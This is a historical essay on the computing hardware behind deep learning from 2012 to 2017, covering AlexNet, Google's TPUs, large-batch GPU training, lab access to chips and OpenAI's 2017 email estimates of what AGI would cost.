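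Coates and colleagues' larger network performed worse than their smaller one, although anyone extrapolating from parameter counts alone would have predicted an improvement. The best face neuron was 88.2% accurate in the network with 1.8 billion parameters and 86.5% accurate in the one with 11.2 billion, and the results for bodies and cats were also worse. They had kept an architecture close to Google's while making it much larger, and they thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

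### AlexNet and its two cards

AlexNet, the network that persuaded most of the field, was much smaller than either of these, with about 60 million parameters. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, and it won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

The network was split into two partly separate halves because of the hardware available, not because recognising photographs requires it. It was trained on two GTX 580 cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory, and was too big for one. The parameters alone would have filled less than a tenth of a card, but training also requires space for the gradients and for the intermediate results of every image in a batch. Each card held half of the neurons in each layer, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers because constant communication would have slowed the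 training.

Training the network took between five and six days. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the main limits on its size were the memory of GPUs at the time and how long they were willing to wait for training. They also predicted that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Unlike the biological forecasts, this one has no date, target or estimate of R, and it concerns only one task. In its favour, it rests on experiments with a working system, whereas Moravec and Legg had to assume that someone would find a suitable algorithm. It was also right about the direction, since results on ImageNet kept improving for several years as networks became larger and deeper.

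The forecast did not include a rate of improvement, which turned out to matter. Hooker compares two later image networks from Google, Inception V3 and V4. V4 has almost twice as many parameters as V3 (41.1 million against 21.8 million), but its accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.2 percentage points higher (80% against 78.8%). The disappointing result at Stanford does not conflict with the forecast, because AlexNet learned from labelled images and its creators tested it on the same task, while Coates and colleagues trained a network to reproduce its input and then checked whether it had happened to learn about faces.

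### From counting processors to counting a week's work

In 2012, people still described large projects by their number of processors. The headline of a *New York Times* report on Google's network was *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012). *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software behind that network as a way to train on tens of thousands of CPU cores.

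Core counts were of little use for comparing systems once 12 GPUs could do the work of 16,000 CPU cores. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still compared them in a keynote speech, setting the 18,432 cores in a 12-GPU system against Google's 16,000, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*. The two counts are not comparable, because a GPU "core" is a single arithmetic unit and a CPU core is a complete processor.

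A more useful measure was the computation a researcher could buy and run in the time they were willing to wait. It depended on the number of GPUs, their speed and utilisation, and the training time, which varied surprisingly little. The longest runs at Stanford, IDSIA and Toronto all took between one and six days. With training time limited to about a week, the size of an experiment depended on how many GPUs a laboratory owned and how well it could connect them.

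The full Stanford system had 64 GPUs, each running at about 10^12 FLOP/s, so it could perform at most 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in three days. OpenAI later estimated that AlexNet's final run took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Both totals are far smaller than the biological estimates. Moravec's figure for the brain implies 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP over a childhood, which would have taken the Stanford system 28 years at full speed.

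The same measurements show that Legg's 2009 estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for two high-end cards was too high. Coates and colleagues measured about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s for one of their 2012 cards, so two cards three years newer than Legg's had less than a quarter of the speed he estimated.

Adding GPUs sped up training only up to a point. Small networks at Stanford gained little speed from extra GPUs, because each one had too little work to do between messages to the others. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes a network with 15 billion parameters on the supercomputers of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where memory and communication between machines were still serious constraints.

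Huang's keynote also estimated how long it would take to train a network the size of a human brain, an example of how people began to combine the old biological figures with the new training runs. He compared Google's network, with its billion connections, to a honey bee's brain. A human brain, he said, has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, 100,000 times as many as Google's network. He assumed that training a network of that size would take 500 million images, 50 times as many as Google had used. Multiplying the two ratios gives a training run 5 million times longer, or about 41,000 years on Google's system.

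A single pass through the images, at 6 FLOP per connection per image, would take 6 × 10^14 × 5 × 10^8 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about five times the childhood estimate based on Moravec's figure.

Neither of Huang's inputs is reliable. Le and colleagues had written that the visual cortex alone was a million times larger than their network, which implies about 10^15 connections in one part of the brain, ten times what Huang assumed for the whole brain. The report of the speech gives no reason for choosing 500 million images, and looking at photographs would teach a system only a fraction of what people can do. Huang also had a commercial interest, because his company sold chips. Still, his method had an advantage over multiplying a brain's speed by eighteen years, because it started from the measured computation used to train a real network.

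### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used this history to argue that the available tools help determine which scientific ideas succeed. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that hardware held back for a long time. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s, reinvented it twice by 1988, and combined it in 1989 with convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. The field did not widely accept deep networks until more than twenty years later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which multiplied matrices slowly because they had to fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. Rival methods based on explicit logical rules ran well on the same machines and in LISP and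 Prolog, the usual languages of AI research. GPUs later removed this obstacle for neural networks, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

She cites the contrast between Google and Stanford as striking evidence. She exaggerates it, but her point holds with the correct figures. The Stanford team used three machines, each with two four-core CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. She says the team needed only two CPU cores and four GPUs.

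The same experiments give some support to the view that neural networks would have prevailed even without GPUs. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the computing power a euro could buy had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, a fortyfold speed-up equals five to eight years of ordinary progress, so the 2010 digit experiment would have become practical on a CPU between about 2015 and 2018. Those dates may be too early, because they assume that past growth would continue, and CPUs were no longer getting faster in the way they used to.

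Google's experiment suggests a shorter delay for anyone with enough money. Le and colleagues used no GPUs and still improved substantially on the best previous result for 22,000 categories. Large companies could probably have shown the value of deep networks with more CPUs, although fewer people could have checked or extended the work.

Raina and colleagues mention that other researchers had already used GPUs to speed up support vector machines, then one of the leading alternatives to neural networks. If neural networks benefited more from the extra computation, that was partly because of how neural networks work. They also needed large labelled datasets, and a laboratory with modern GPUs in 1990 would still have lacked anything like ImageNet.

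Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test what would have happened with different hardware. The evidence best fits a limited version of her argument, in which GPUs probably brought the success of deep learning forward by several years and allowed small university groups to take part. It gives much less support to the claim that GPUs made an inferior method win.

Hooker's argument is stronger when applied to designs within deep learning. At first, Coates and colleagues' program reached only 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than 10^12. They then changed the network so that groups of neurons took input from exactly the same part of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 7 and 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Hooker describes a more serious case from 2019, when Paul Barham and Michael Isard examined capsule networks, a proposed alternative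 to convolutional networks. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because they depend on operations other than large matrix multiplications.

Projections that compare a requirement in FLOP with the FLOP a budget can buy assume that the future algorithm will use the chips about as efficiently as current algorithms do. If general AI needed an algorithm that ran at a hundredth of a GPU's usual speed, the hardware to train it would cost a hundred times what its operation count suggests, unless someone paid for a different chip that suited the algorithm better.

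## 2013 to 2017: Google's own chips and unequal access to hardware

In 2013, Google decided to develop a chip for neural networks. Its engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006 but had not built any, because the few programs that could use it could run almost free on the company's spare computers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) attributes the change to a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised their speech.

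### The three-minute projection

Jouppi and colleagues give the three minutes and the doubling but not the calculation that connects them. It probably had this form:

extra FLOP/s needed = users × (seconds of speech per day ÷ 86,400) × FLOP per second of speech

If, for example, a billion people each spoke to Google for three minutes a day, or 1/480 of the day, about two million would be speaking at any moment on average, and more at busy times. Each would need a neural network running for as long as they spoke. Google expected that processing this speech on ordinary CPUs would take as much computing power as it already owned.

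The new capacity needed is proportional to the guess about how long people would speak, so one minute a day would have needed only a third as much. That would still have been a large expense for a single feature, which gave Google good reason to want a cheaper chip even if the guess of three minutes was too high.

The projection estimated the cost of running models, not of training them. Demand for running models recurs daily and grows with the number of users, while a training run happens once. Google also knew that the technology worked, whereas anyone projecting the cost of general AI had to guess at R. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training and ordered a chip for running models, with a target of ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, dates the project's start to late 2013, and Google had the chips in its data centres in 2015.

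### A grid of multipliers

The main part of the first TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip first loads a weight into every cell. Input numbers then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while the running totals move down. Each total that leaves the bottom of the grid is the sum of 256 products.

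This design, called a systolic array, dates from the 1970s. It lets the chip fetch a number from memory once and use it in many cells. The grid also needs few instructions, so control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

Using 8-bit integers saves more energy and space, since multiplying two of them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Once training has finished, engineers can usually round the weights to 8-bit integers without losing much accuracy. The grid has 65,536 cells, each doing two operations 700 million times a second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. These are integer operations, so they do not count as FLOP.

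Jouppi and colleagues compared the chip with an Intel Haswell CPU and an NVIDIA K80 GPU on six programs that represented 95% of Google's demand for running neural networks. In the table, the lower figure in each range is an average that counts the six programs equally, and the higher one is weighted by how much Google used each program.

| TPU compared with | Speed per chip | Performance per watt, whole server | Performance per watt, without the host computer |
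|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 14.5–29 times | 17–34 times | 41–83 times |
| K80 GPU | 13–15 times | 14–16 times | 25–29 times |

According to the paper's summary, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the GPU or CPU, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Those ranges fit the comparison with the CPU much better than the one with the GPU.

The test conditions also put the GPU at a disadvantage. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests together, but users have to wait while a batch fills up. One of the programs had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 37% of its maximum output and the TPU to 80%. Google also switched off the K80's faster "boost" mode, because running it all the time would have required more power and cooling. Both conditions made sense for a company choosing servers in 2015, but a test run under them reveals little about how GPUs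 perform in training, where no user is waiting for an answer. By the time the paper appeared, NVIDIA was selling a newer GPU, the P100.

The TPU rarely came near its peak speed, mostly because its arithmetic units had to wait for weights to arrive from memory. Across the six programs, it averaged 23% of peak and ranged from 3% to 93%.

If price-performance doubles every two years, a fifteenfold gain equals nearly eight years of ordinary progress. That gain does not belong in a projection of training compute, because the first TPU could not train models, as Google's Jeff Dean told Fortune (2017). Google also would not publish what it paid for chips, so outsiders did not know the gain per dollar, and Jouppi and colleagues used watts as a stand-in for cost.

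### What a training chip needs

By late 2014, a factory was already making the first TPU, and Google's engineers had concluded that training was now the bottleneck in producing new models. According to Jouppi, people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists what makes a training chip harder to build, including the need for a wider range of numbers, more memory, more flexible programming and closer coordination between chips.

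Low-precision numbers are a problem for training because it changes each weight in tiny steps. If a chip stores a weight between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, the 256 possible values are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding and the network stops learning. The second TPU used a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit number but keeps only two or three significant digits. The chip multiplied in this format and added up the products in 32 bits so that small contributions were not lost.

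The intermediate results a chip must keep during training can fill ten times as much memory as the weights. Google gave the second TPU memory with 20 times the bandwidth of the first, and added units for operations other than matrix multiplication. In 2015, while the chip was being designed, researchers published batch normalisation, which could speed up training by as much as 14 times. It required many operations that the planned chip did slowly, so the engineers had to enlarge the non-matrix units. Hooker's hardware lottery can therefore also affect companies that design their own chips, because algorithms may change before a chip is finished.

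A single chip of the new design would still have taken two to sixteen months to train one of Google's commercial models. Google therefore built fast connections into the chip and joined 256 chips into one machine, in a grid whose opposite edges were also connected. If the work divided perfectly, sixteen months of training would take two days. Google announced the new TPU in May 2017 and said each four-chip board could perform up to 180 trillion FLOP/s.

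### Training on 256 GPUs

A month later, Facebook showed that GPU servers connected by ordinary Ethernet could also share a single training run. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet. Training took 29 hours on one server with eight P100 GPUs and one hour on 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total.

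They used data parallelism, which repeats four steps:

1. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the network and takes 32 images that no other GPU has.
2. It runs the forward and backward passes and finds the gradient for its own images.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and add them up.
4. Every GPU makes the same change to its weights, so the copies stay identical.

Here, every GPU waits for the slowest one before each update, whereas in Google's experiment with 16,000 cores, the copies of the network sent their gradients without waiting for each other.

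Coates and colleagues had avoided this method in 2013 because their gradients would have taken too long to send over Ethernet. ResNet-50 is smaller and Facebook's network was faster. Its gradients fill 100 megabytes, and adding them up across the servers means moving about twice that much. The backward pass takes about an eighth of a second. To finish the exchange in that time, each server needs

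200 megabytes ÷ 0.125 seconds = 1.6 gigabytes per second, or 12.8 gigabits per second.

The servers had 50-gigabit-per-second connections. They began sending the gradients of the last layers while the GPUs were still calculating those of the earlier layers, so the exchange added little time. A network with many more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic would have scaled less well.

The harder problem was keeping the network accurate. With eight GPUs, each update uses the average gradient of 256 images. With 256 GPUs, it uses 8,192 images, and the number of updates in 90 epochs falls from 450,000 to about 14,000. Goyal and colleagues compensated by multiplying the learning rate, which scales each update, by 32. One large step has about the same effect as 32 small ones if the gradient hardly changes along the way. The gradient changes quickly at the start of training, so they began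 with the original learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five epochs.

| Images per update | Learning rate | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | Rising from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

The last result matches the first to within the variation between runs. But errors began to increase above 8,192 images, and training failed completely above about 65,000. Even at Facebook, Goyal and colleagues did not have enough GPUs for the largest cases and had to simulate them on a single server.

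In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (November 2017), Akiba and Suzuki trained ResNet-50 in 15 minutes using 1,024 P100s and about 32,000 images per update. They needed further changes to the training method, and their network was 74.9% accurate, compared with about 76.3% for Facebook's.

Using more GPUs shortened training but did not reduce the total computation. The eight-GPU run took 232 GPU-hours, and the runs with 256 and 1,024 GPUs took about 256 each. Laboratories could therefore train larger models in the time they were willing to wait. In a week, 256 GPUs could now put about 29 times as much computation into one model as eight could.

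Ilya Sutskever, by then leading research at OpenAI, explained the consequences to Musk in a June 2017 email later released in Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that a large cluster used to be able to run more experiments but could not run a single large one quickly, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Now that hundreds of GPUs could work on one experiment, he said, the smallest cluster that could keep up had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. Sutskever was asking for ten times as many GPUs within two months, so he had a motive to stress the point. Goyal and colleagues' timings support his reasoning for image networks, but not the exact factor.

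### How other laboratories got chips

Facebook designed its own servers for the P100, and the Chinese search company Baidu had built a machine with 144 GPUs in 2015. Most other laboratories had to buy, rent or request what NVIDIA and the cloud companies offered.

In April 2016, NVIDIA announced its own server, the DGX-1, which contained eight P100s and cost $129,000. Smith and Cutress (2016), in *NVIDIA Unveils the DGX-1 HPC Server*, expected it to be the only way to get a P100 until other manufacturers shipped their servers in early 2017. Matching the number of GPUs that Facebook used would have taken 32 DGX-1s, which would have cost $4.1 million.

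In August 2016, Jensen Huang delivered a DGX-1 to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Fortune (2016) reported that Huang had written on the machine that it was the world's first, although NVIDIA had planned to send the earliest machines to universities in May. Feldman (2016), in *NVIDIA Delivers DGX-1 Supercomputer in a Box to OpenAI*, was unsure whether OpenAI had paid for it. Musk had already publicly thanked NVIDIA for "donating" it, however, and Fortune (2024) also calls it a donation.

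Sutskever called the machine a huge advance. It had the same number and type of GPUs as the single server on which Facebook later took 29 hours to train ResNet-50. NVIDIA also benefited. Data Center Knowledge's *Why Nvidia Gifted Elon Musk’s AI Non-Profit Its Latest Supercomputer* (2016) points out that the company wanted a leading AI team to be seen using its hardware.

A month later, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for a much larger supply. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk the proposed terms on 16 September 2016, and the litigation later made them public. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a list price of $60 million. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would still have to pay the difference. From the end of 2016, Microsoft would provide clusters of K80s, the GPU that Google had compared with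 its first TPU. In return, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's machine-learning software and promote it to other researchers, and would promote Azure as its preferred public cloud.

Musk replied that the terms made him nauseous. He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time, with no contract and no certainty for either side. Altman said that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause, and that OpenAI had also wanted only donated time at first, until its researchers asked for more certainty that the capacity would be available. Four days later, an aide told Musk that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m" with no promotion required, and that either side could end the agreement at any time. It is unclear from the email whether OpenAI would still pay $10 million. Musk agreed, provided that Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing.

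The original offer was large, since $60 million would keep about 2,300 GPUs running for three years at an assumed list price of $1 an hour each. But Microsoft could cancel the agreement at any time, so OpenAI could not rely on it to plan three years of experiments, which was the concern its researchers had raised.

In 2017, Google gave outside researchers free access to some of its own hardware. Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* describes a cluster of 1,000 TPU boards for researchers, who had to publish their findings and might have to release their code. The cluster was about as large as sixteen of Google's 256-chip machines, but many research groups had to share it. TOP500 reported that Google began renting boards to the public in February 2018 for $6.50 an hour.

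### Miners and the licence for gaming cards

Many small laboratories bought gaming cards instead. NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, released in 2017 at $699, was about as fast at 32-bit arithmetic as the P100s in a DGX-1, which cost about $16,000 per GPU. The DGX-1's price also covered faster memory, fast links between the GPUs and the rest of the server, but the gaming card was far cheaper for experiments that fitted on one or two cards.

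Cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards, because mining Ethereum and similar currencies meant repeating a calculation that GPUs do well. Miners bought cards in bulk as the coins rose in value in 2017. By January 2018, shops had sold out of popular models or were charging far more than list price, and NVIDIA was asking retailers to put gamers first.

At the end of 2017, NVIDIA changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards, prohibiting the software's use in data centres except for blockchain processing. Companies could therefore use the cards in data centres to mine cryptocurrency but not to train neural networks. NVIDIA said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards on a smaller scale.

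Because of the shortage, few buyers could get gaming cards at list price in early 2018, and the licence prevented companies from using the cards for large training runs in data centres. Both problems complicate projections of price-performance that calculate FLOP/s per dollar from those list prices.

### Planning with and without the chips

In their general form, projections multiply a budget by price-performance, which assumes that anyone with enough money could buy the computation. In 2017, this assumption did not fit most laboratories well. The table shows what three machines could do at a third of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column uses 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, the computation in a childhood based on Moravec's estimate.

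| Machine | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP in a week | Time for a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX-1 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 32 years |
| 32 servers with eight P100s each | 5.4 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1 year |
| Google's 256-chip TPU machine | 1.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^21 | 6 months |

On the same assumptions, Google's 2018 rental price bought about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar, so the childhood would have cost $1.7 million. A rich university could have raised that, but to finish in a week it would have needed about 1,570 boards at once, more than Google had set aside for all the researchers in its free programme.

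Google's engineers could decide how many chips to use. They knew in 2014 that one chip would take months to train a commercial model, so they designed a machine with 256 of them. OpenAI's supply in 2016 depended on a gift and on a discount that Microsoft could withdraw. Outsiders trying to predict when someone would build general AI also had to estimate what Google could afford, but Google did not publish what it paid for its chips or how many it had in total. When OpenAI's founders compared themselves with their rivals in 2017, they had to guess how many GPUs Google had.

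## 2017: OpenAI estimates what general AI would cost

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk in an email that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Computers might also be too slow, he wrote, but nobody could tell. He thought massive clusters were worth having but mattered less than the talented people who produced the ideas. OpenAI (2024) released this email and many later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post responding to Musk's lawsuit.

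OpenAI also did not base its first fundraising target on an estimate of computation. Co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. By March 2024, according to OpenAI, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

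Sutskever's priorities changed while OpenAI was working on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. OpenAI started with a simpler version that has one player on each side. Its program learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play needs no recordings of human games, and the opponent improves along with the learner, so a laboratory can keep getting more training by adding computers.

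On 12 June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though these experiments covered only the one-against-one game and used very small neural networks. He said the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. In the same email, he asked for ten times as many GPUs and wrote that without them OpenAI could not finish its projects even in theory. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

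OpenAI says that in early 2017 it calculated how much computation an AGI would need, but the emails it released to support this are from June and July, and none contains the calculation. An email of 12 July comes closest.

### The premises of the July email

Sutskever sent the email, titled "The business of building AGI", to Musk and Brockman. He began by writing that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of their ideas, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He called this a fact about human psychology more than about AI. If he was right, the size of a useful experiment depended only on how much computation the cluster could do in 7 to 10 days.

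The longest runs at Stanford, IDSIA and Toronto roughly fit this limit, since they had all taken less than a week. But the limit is only a habit, and a laboratory willing to wait 100 days for an important result would get ten times as much computation from the same chips as in a 10-day run.

Sutskever's second premise was that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years. That is a doubling every 3.6 months and a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. If price-performance doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues found for AI accelerators, the gain over the same period is only four to six times. Sutskever knew his rate was unusual and expected it to come from new, highly parallel chips, not from smaller transistors or faster clocks.

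Some recent chips supported Sutskever's argument. Google's first TPU was about 15 times faster than a GPU at running models. In May 2017, NVIDIA announced the V100, a GPU with special circuits for multiplying matrices. Its peak speed was about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, six times that of the P100. But at tenfold growth a year, the industry would need another jump of that size every nine months, and designers can remove general-purpose circuits or halve the precision of the numbers only so many times. Parallelism lets a network use twice as many arithmetic units, but the extra units still cost money. Sutskever did not specify whether he meant speed per chip or speed per dollar, and only an increase in speed per dollar lets a fixed budget buy more computation.

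The third premise was that researchers would find the necessary ideas once they had fast enough hardware. Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use what it had learned about counting to learn multiplication, and then use both to solve word problems. They also did not know how to make a system curious, or make it look for underlying causes as a scientist does. But since 2016 he had changed his view of how people would find such ideas. Neural networks were among the oldest ideas in AI, and they had worked once computers were fast enough. He therefore expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. He compared them to physicists, who would quickly work out the laws of the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

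This is a lot to conclude from one success. More computation had not helped Coates and colleagues, whose larger network did worse than their smaller one. Sutskever had better evidence from Google, which had recently used about 100 times the usual computation to search automatically for a good classifier design, a job researchers normally do themselves. Facebook's 256-GPU result suggested that other laboratories could also run much bigger experiments. Google's search supports the claim that computation can replace some human effort in improving a known type of network, but it is much weaker evidence that computation will produce new ideas.

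In his last premise, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially but had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", though he did not give the reason.

He estimated that in as little as four years, by about 2021, each overnight experiment might use enough computation to have a real chance of producing AGI, if OpenAI had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a simulated world of competing AI agents. On this schedule, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025, somewhat before Shane Legg's mean date of 2028.

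### The request for 5,000 GPUs

Sutskever's immediate request was smaller. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to operate over the next year. Musk typically gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), so the expansion would have used up most of a year's donations from him.

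The equipment budget comes to about $2,700 for each of the 4,400 extra GPUs. Buying them in DGX-1 servers, at about $16,000 per GPU, would have cost $71 million, so OpenAI was probably planning to fill cheaper servers with gaming cards, which sold for around $700. NVIDIA's licence change at the end of the year would have made that plan harder.

If each GPU had a peak speed of 10^13 FLOP/s and achieved a third of it, 5,000 of them would perform 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days. This is a quarter of the computation a brain performs during childhood, based on Moravec's estimate.

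Sutskever justified the request by comparing OpenAI with its rivals. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's in-house AI laboratory, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, he wrote, had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He had worked at Google, but these figures were still guesses. He also wrote that Google Brain had ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else, which conflicts with his own estimate that it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, less than 1% of his figure for Google Brain.

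### What $10 billion could buy

The email never states the requirement in FLOP, so any such figure is a reconstruction and not OpenAI's own. The simplest one supposes that OpenAI spends the whole $10 billion on the GPUs of 2016–17 and runs them for ten days at a third of their peak speed:

FLOP = ($10 billion ÷ price per GPU) × peak speed × 1/3 × 864,000 seconds

| Hardware | Price per GPU | Peak FLOP/s per GPU | GPUs for $10 billion | FLOP in ten days |
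|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100s in DGX-1 servers | $16,100 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 620,000 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| GPUs at the price in OpenAI's request | $2,700 | 10^13 (assumed) | 3.7 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| V100s | $10,000 (assumed) | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The last row is the most generous because it includes no money for servers, networks or buildings. It also assumes that NVIDIA could have supplied a million V100s, and that a million chips could work on one model as efficiently as a few hundred. The result is about six times the computation in a childhood, using Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

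However, Sutskever expected spending to rise each year, rather than to buy everything in 2017. If spending started at $12 million and grew by a constant factor to a total of $10 billion after four years, it would have to grow about ninefold a year, and nearly 90% of the money would go on hardware in the fourth year. By then, if his second premise was right and prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy 10,000 times as much speed. The V100 figure would rise to 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP, or to 3.6 × 10^30 after five years of the same growth in speed per dollar. Even a twelve-hour night on the four-year hardware would provide 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

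So the claim that $10 billion is enough could assume a requirement of 4 × 10^24 FLOP or one a million times larger. The later purchase fits the email better, since Sutskever wrote of exponential spending and of what AGI would "ultimately" cost. But on that reading, the estimate depends almost entirely on the predicted speed-up. If price-performance doubled every two years instead, $10 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP after four years, and a system that needed 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP would cost $25 trillion.

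Unlike most of the biological estimates, the budget covers failed attempts as well as a successful run, because a laboratory can reuse its chips for each experiment. Running experiments overnight for two to four years would give OpenAI roughly 700 to 1,500 attempts at finding the algorithm, and the extra cost would mostly be electricity and staff.

In the request for 5,000 GPUs, running the equipment for a year cost 40–50% as much as buying it. At the same ratio, running $10 billion of hardware would cost $4–5 billion a year. This may explain how OpenAI's founders could estimate a total of under $10 billion for hardware and also conclude, as the company later put it, that they would need billions of dollars every year.

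### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an internal document at around the same time called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter very little. Amodei recalled listing seven things that do:

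1. the amount of raw computation;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers;
4. the length of training;
5. a goal for the training that keeps working as the system grows, such as predicting text or winning a game;
6. and 7. methods of keeping the numbers in the network stable, so that a larger run does not break down.

Amodei and Sutskever both expected progress to come mostly from scale, but Amodei's list is harder to turn into a budget. If the list is right, a laboratory could spend the full $10 billion on chips and still fail because its data were too narrow. His example is GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text. Getting better at predicting that text did not make it much better at other tasks. Improvement across tasks began with GPT-2, which learned from a wide selection of web pages. Sutskever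 hoped that self-play would provide the experience, but playing Dota 2 teaches a program only about that game.

Amodei's description of the document gives no figure for the computation required, so the document is not evidence for the $10 billion figure. Its date is also uncertain. He places it in 2017, but he told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He says that he still holds the hypothesis, and he has an obvious interest in having been right early. His other recollections are more cautious. He told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. These statements suggest that in 2017 he had a list of ingredients and a strong hunch, and that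 the measurements came later.

### A plan to control the chips

Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and described two ways to do it. The first was a four-chip card that someone, whose name OpenAI has redacted, said he could build in two years. Sutskever rated the card as equivalent to a third-generation TPU and thought that enough of them would put OpenAI almost level with Google. The second was to get exclusive access to the chip design of Cerebras, a young company. He considered that design far ahead of both the card and Google's chips.

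Manufacturers normally make many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras planned to leave the wafer whole and use it as a single processor. Data moves much faster within a piece of silicon than between separate chips, so the design could reduce the communication delays that limited large clusters.

Exclusive access to Cerebras's chips would have raised the computation OpenAI got for its money without helping its rivals. Buying more NVIDIA cards would not have given it this advantage, because Google and Facebook could buy the same ones. But Cerebras did not yet have a product, and Sutskever added the condition "if they're real". In March 2018, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Cerebras expected to have a chip to test in August. She also reported that many of its recent enquiries came from companies upset about NVIDIA's new licence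 for gaming cards.

The founders discussed the idea with Musk on 13 July 2017, the day after the email. In his notes, Brockman called it a "reverse merger", a deal in which the company formally taken over ends up in control. Musk also told him to do whatever was needed about GPUs. A week later, Sutskever listed the next steps, which included designing a for-profit structure and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras. By September, Sutskever had a strong impression that any purchase would go through Musk's car company, Tesla. He objected that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

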